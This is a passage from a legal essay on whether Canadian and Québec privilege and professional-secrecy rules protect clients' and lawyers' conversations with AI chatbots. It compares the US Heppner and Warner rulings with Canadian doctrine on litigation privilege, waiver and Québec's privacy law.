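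The same rules apply in Québec. In *Lizotte v. Aviva Insurance Company of Canada* (2016), an investigator looking into a claims adjuster's conduct relied on a statute that let her demand "any document" from an insurer. The Supreme Court of Canada held that those general words did not override litigation privilege, and confirmed that litigation privilege is not part of professional secrecy in Québec law.

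Mondaq's *AI and legal privilege* says that US work product would map only "in part" onto litigation privilege. The main differences concern purpose, need and duration:

| | Work product under the US federal civil rule | Canadian litigation privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Litigants without lawyers | Covered | Covered |
| Required purpose | Because of expected litigation, in many courts | Litigation must be the dominant purpose |
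| Opponent who needs the material | Can obtain ordinary work product by showing substantial need | Must fit a defined exception, such as public safety or the innocence of an accused person |
| Duration | Usually outlasts the case | Ends with the case and any closely related proceedings |

### Waiver and the missing lawyer

Caron and Guimond-Valcourt's main argument for AI users is that waiver of professional secrecy "is never presumed". They ask whether a client who reasonably believed an AI exchange was confidential could lose that quasi-constitutional protection just because the client or the client's lawyer used the tool. They expect the answer to depend on the facts.

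The argument works only if professional secrecy already covered the exchange. Section 9 protects what people confide to professionals whom the law binds to secrecy, and an AI company is not one of them. In the other provinces, the Supreme Court's test from *Solosky v. The Queen* similarly requires a communication between solicitor and client. If the client with the collapsed roof lived in Montréal and asked ChatGPT about her claim without involving a lawyer, she would have no professional secrecy to waive, even if she reasonably believed the chat was private.

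Canadian law sometimes extends solicitor-client privilege to third parties, as US law does under *Kovel*. In *General Accident v. Chrusz* (1999), the Ontario Court of Appeal considered when the privilege covers communications with a third party. One judge's test was whether the third party's function was essential to the relationship between client and lawyer. A chatbot that translates a client's messages to her lawyer might meet that test, but one she consults on her own for a second opinion probably would not.

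The waiver argument is more useful when the client has already received legal advice. If she pastes her lawyer's letter about the case into ChatGPT to have it explained, the builder can argue that she has given up the professional secrecy that covered it. Rakoff took that view of what Heppner's lawyers had told him. Snider thinks a Canadian court might do the same by treating the input as the client's own disclosure outside the lawyer-client relationship (*Privilege in the GenAI world*, 2026).

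A client can waive privilege without meaning to, even if courts never presume waiver. Blakes' *Protecting privilege in a changing legal landscape* gives the examples of selectively disclosing privileged communications and relying on legal advice to support a claim or defence. In both, the client uses part of the advice against an opponent who cannot see the rest. The client who has a letter explained to her gains no such advantage over the builder, so a court has less reason to find waiver on grounds of fairness. She would still have to show that she reasonably expected confidentiality. That would be easier if she had turned off training, and harder if the tool had displayed a warning not to enter confidential information.

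A client's position is better still if her lawyer used the AI tool without asking her. The privilege belongs to the client and only the client may waive it, as Snider notes. She should not normally lose it through her lawyer's careless upload. No Canadian court has decided this either, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial intelligence*.

### The email comparison

Caron and Guimond-Valcourt compare the problem to the debates of the 1990s over whether using email defeated a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Courts eventually concluded that email does not in itself end professional secrecy. Lawyers then had to learn to use it carefully. The Barreau de Montréal (2017), the city's bar association, warned that someone blind-copied on an email might reply to all and reveal that they had received it. Its guide also cited a ruling that professional secrecy covered a person's name and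 email address.

The two lawyers concede that AI raises different issues because the technology itself processes, stores and may reuse what users enter. As in the US debate over *Heppner*, this difference is smaller than it appears, because email providers also store messages and some AI contracts forbid reuse.

A more important difference is who receives the message. When a client emails her lawyer, the provider carries the message to someone who owes her a duty of secrecy. Heppner's prompts went to Claude, and Claude answered them. The comparison with email therefore helps a client whose protected exchange with a lawyer passes through an AI tool, for instance when her lawyer uses one to summarise her emails. It is of little help to a client who consults a chatbot alone, because courts never had to decide whether an email with no human recipient was a request for legal advice.

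### Heppner's and Warner's facts under Canadian law

Heppner would probably fail to establish solicitor-client privilege in Canada too, since no lawyer took part in his chats. Gluckstein's *Sharing Information With AI Agents* describes Rakoff's reasoning as consistent with long-standing Canadian principles, which is accurate on this point.

Heppner would have a much better chance with litigation privilege. *Blank* requires neither a lawyer's request nor a link to the lawyer's strategy, both of which Rakoff found missing. Heppner knew he was the target of an investigation when he outlined his defence, so he could argue that litigation was his dominant purpose. The criminal setting should not defeat the claim, because the files in *Blank* also came from a prosecution.

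Some Canadian lawyers expect this difference to matter. The law firm Thomson Rogers writes that litigation privilege may protect documents people prepare on their own initiative. A lawyer quoted in Law Times' *Your client is using ChatGPT. Is that a privilege problem?* expects Canadian courts to take a "more functional and practical approach" than Rakoff did. The Commercial Litigation Blog instead describes litigation privilege and work product as protecting counsel's preparation. That description might help prosecutors, but it is hard to reconcile with Fish's statement that the privilege exists even without a lawyer.

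Prosecutors would do better to argue waiver. Thomson Rogers warns that a court may find waiver where a client uses a consumer tool with weak safeguards and no lawyer requested the work. Fish's view of confidentiality weighs against waiver, although he was discussing information that lawyers collect from outsiders, not material that a litigant gives to an outsider. Canadian courts could adopt the adversary test from *Warner*, under which Heppner would probably keep his protection. Because the privilege does not depend on confidentiality, that test suits it better than a rule under which any disclosure waives it.

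Warner would probably win in Canada as she did in Michigan. She was preparing her own case, and a chat in which she drafted a motion would easily meet the dominant-purpose test. It is more doubtful that a chat with several purposes would meet it. If she had asked for a summary of her dismissal to use equally in the lawsuit and in job interviews, litigation would not be the summary's dominant purpose. Blakes' *Prompts and production* sensibly advises people to treat AI chats as producible unless they have a valid claim of privilege.

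Canadian law would protect Warner's chats more strongly than US law while her lawsuit lasted, but for less time. Gilbarco could not obtain them merely by showing substantial need, because the Supreme Court of Canada rejected case-by-case balancing in *Lizotte*. But the privilege would end with her lawsuit and any closely related proceedings. Blank won because the prosecution was over and his lawsuit about how officials had conducted it did not revive the government's privilege. If Warner later sued a different employer over a separate dismissal, that employer could seek any relevant old chats.

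### Rules for lawyers who use AI in Québec

Even if using an AI tool does not waive privilege, a lawyer who enters client information into it may break professional rules. Article 20 of Québec's Code of Professional Conduct of Lawyers includes duties of competence, prudence and confidentiality. The Canadian Bar Association's *Privilege and Confidentiality for Lawyers in Private Practice* explains that the ethical duty of confidentiality covers everything a lawyer learns while working for a client, whatever its source. The duty therefore covers facts that privilege does not, such as something a neighbour tells the lawyer about the builder.

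The Barreau du Québec, the province's bar, warns lawyers in *L'intelligence artificielle générative* about the risks to professional secrecy and personal information. Its *Guide pratique pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle générative* is for people who represent themselves and covers the difference between legal information and legal advice, as well as court directives on AI.

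Québec's privacy reform, Law 25, adds duties that do not depend on privilege. Fasken (2026) explains that before a business acquires or overhauls a system that handles personal information, it must assess the effects on privacy, including those of any transfer outside Québec. Under section 17, the information may leave the province only if the assessment shows that it would be adequately protected, and a written agreement must take account of the results. DataGuidance notes that this also applies when an outside company handles the information on the business's behalf.

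A Montréal law firm that wants to put client files into a chatbot hosted in the United States therefore has to examine where the data goes and what the contract requires there, even if the provider promises not to train on the files. The client with the collapsed roof does not have to do this before typing in her own story, because the rules apply to businesses.

These duties are hardest on small firms. Diab (2026), in *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, reports that their lawyers find ChatGPT and Claude useful and relatively cheap but are unsure whether they may upload client documents. Baker McKenzie describes a cautious practice of telling clients about AI use and keeping privileged information out of generative AI tools altogether. Taken literally, this would stop a lawyer from using even a well-protected enterprise tool on much of a client's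 file. Caron and Guimond-Valcourt's question about the right tool for the task is less restrictive, because the answer can depend on the tool's contract and where it stores the data.
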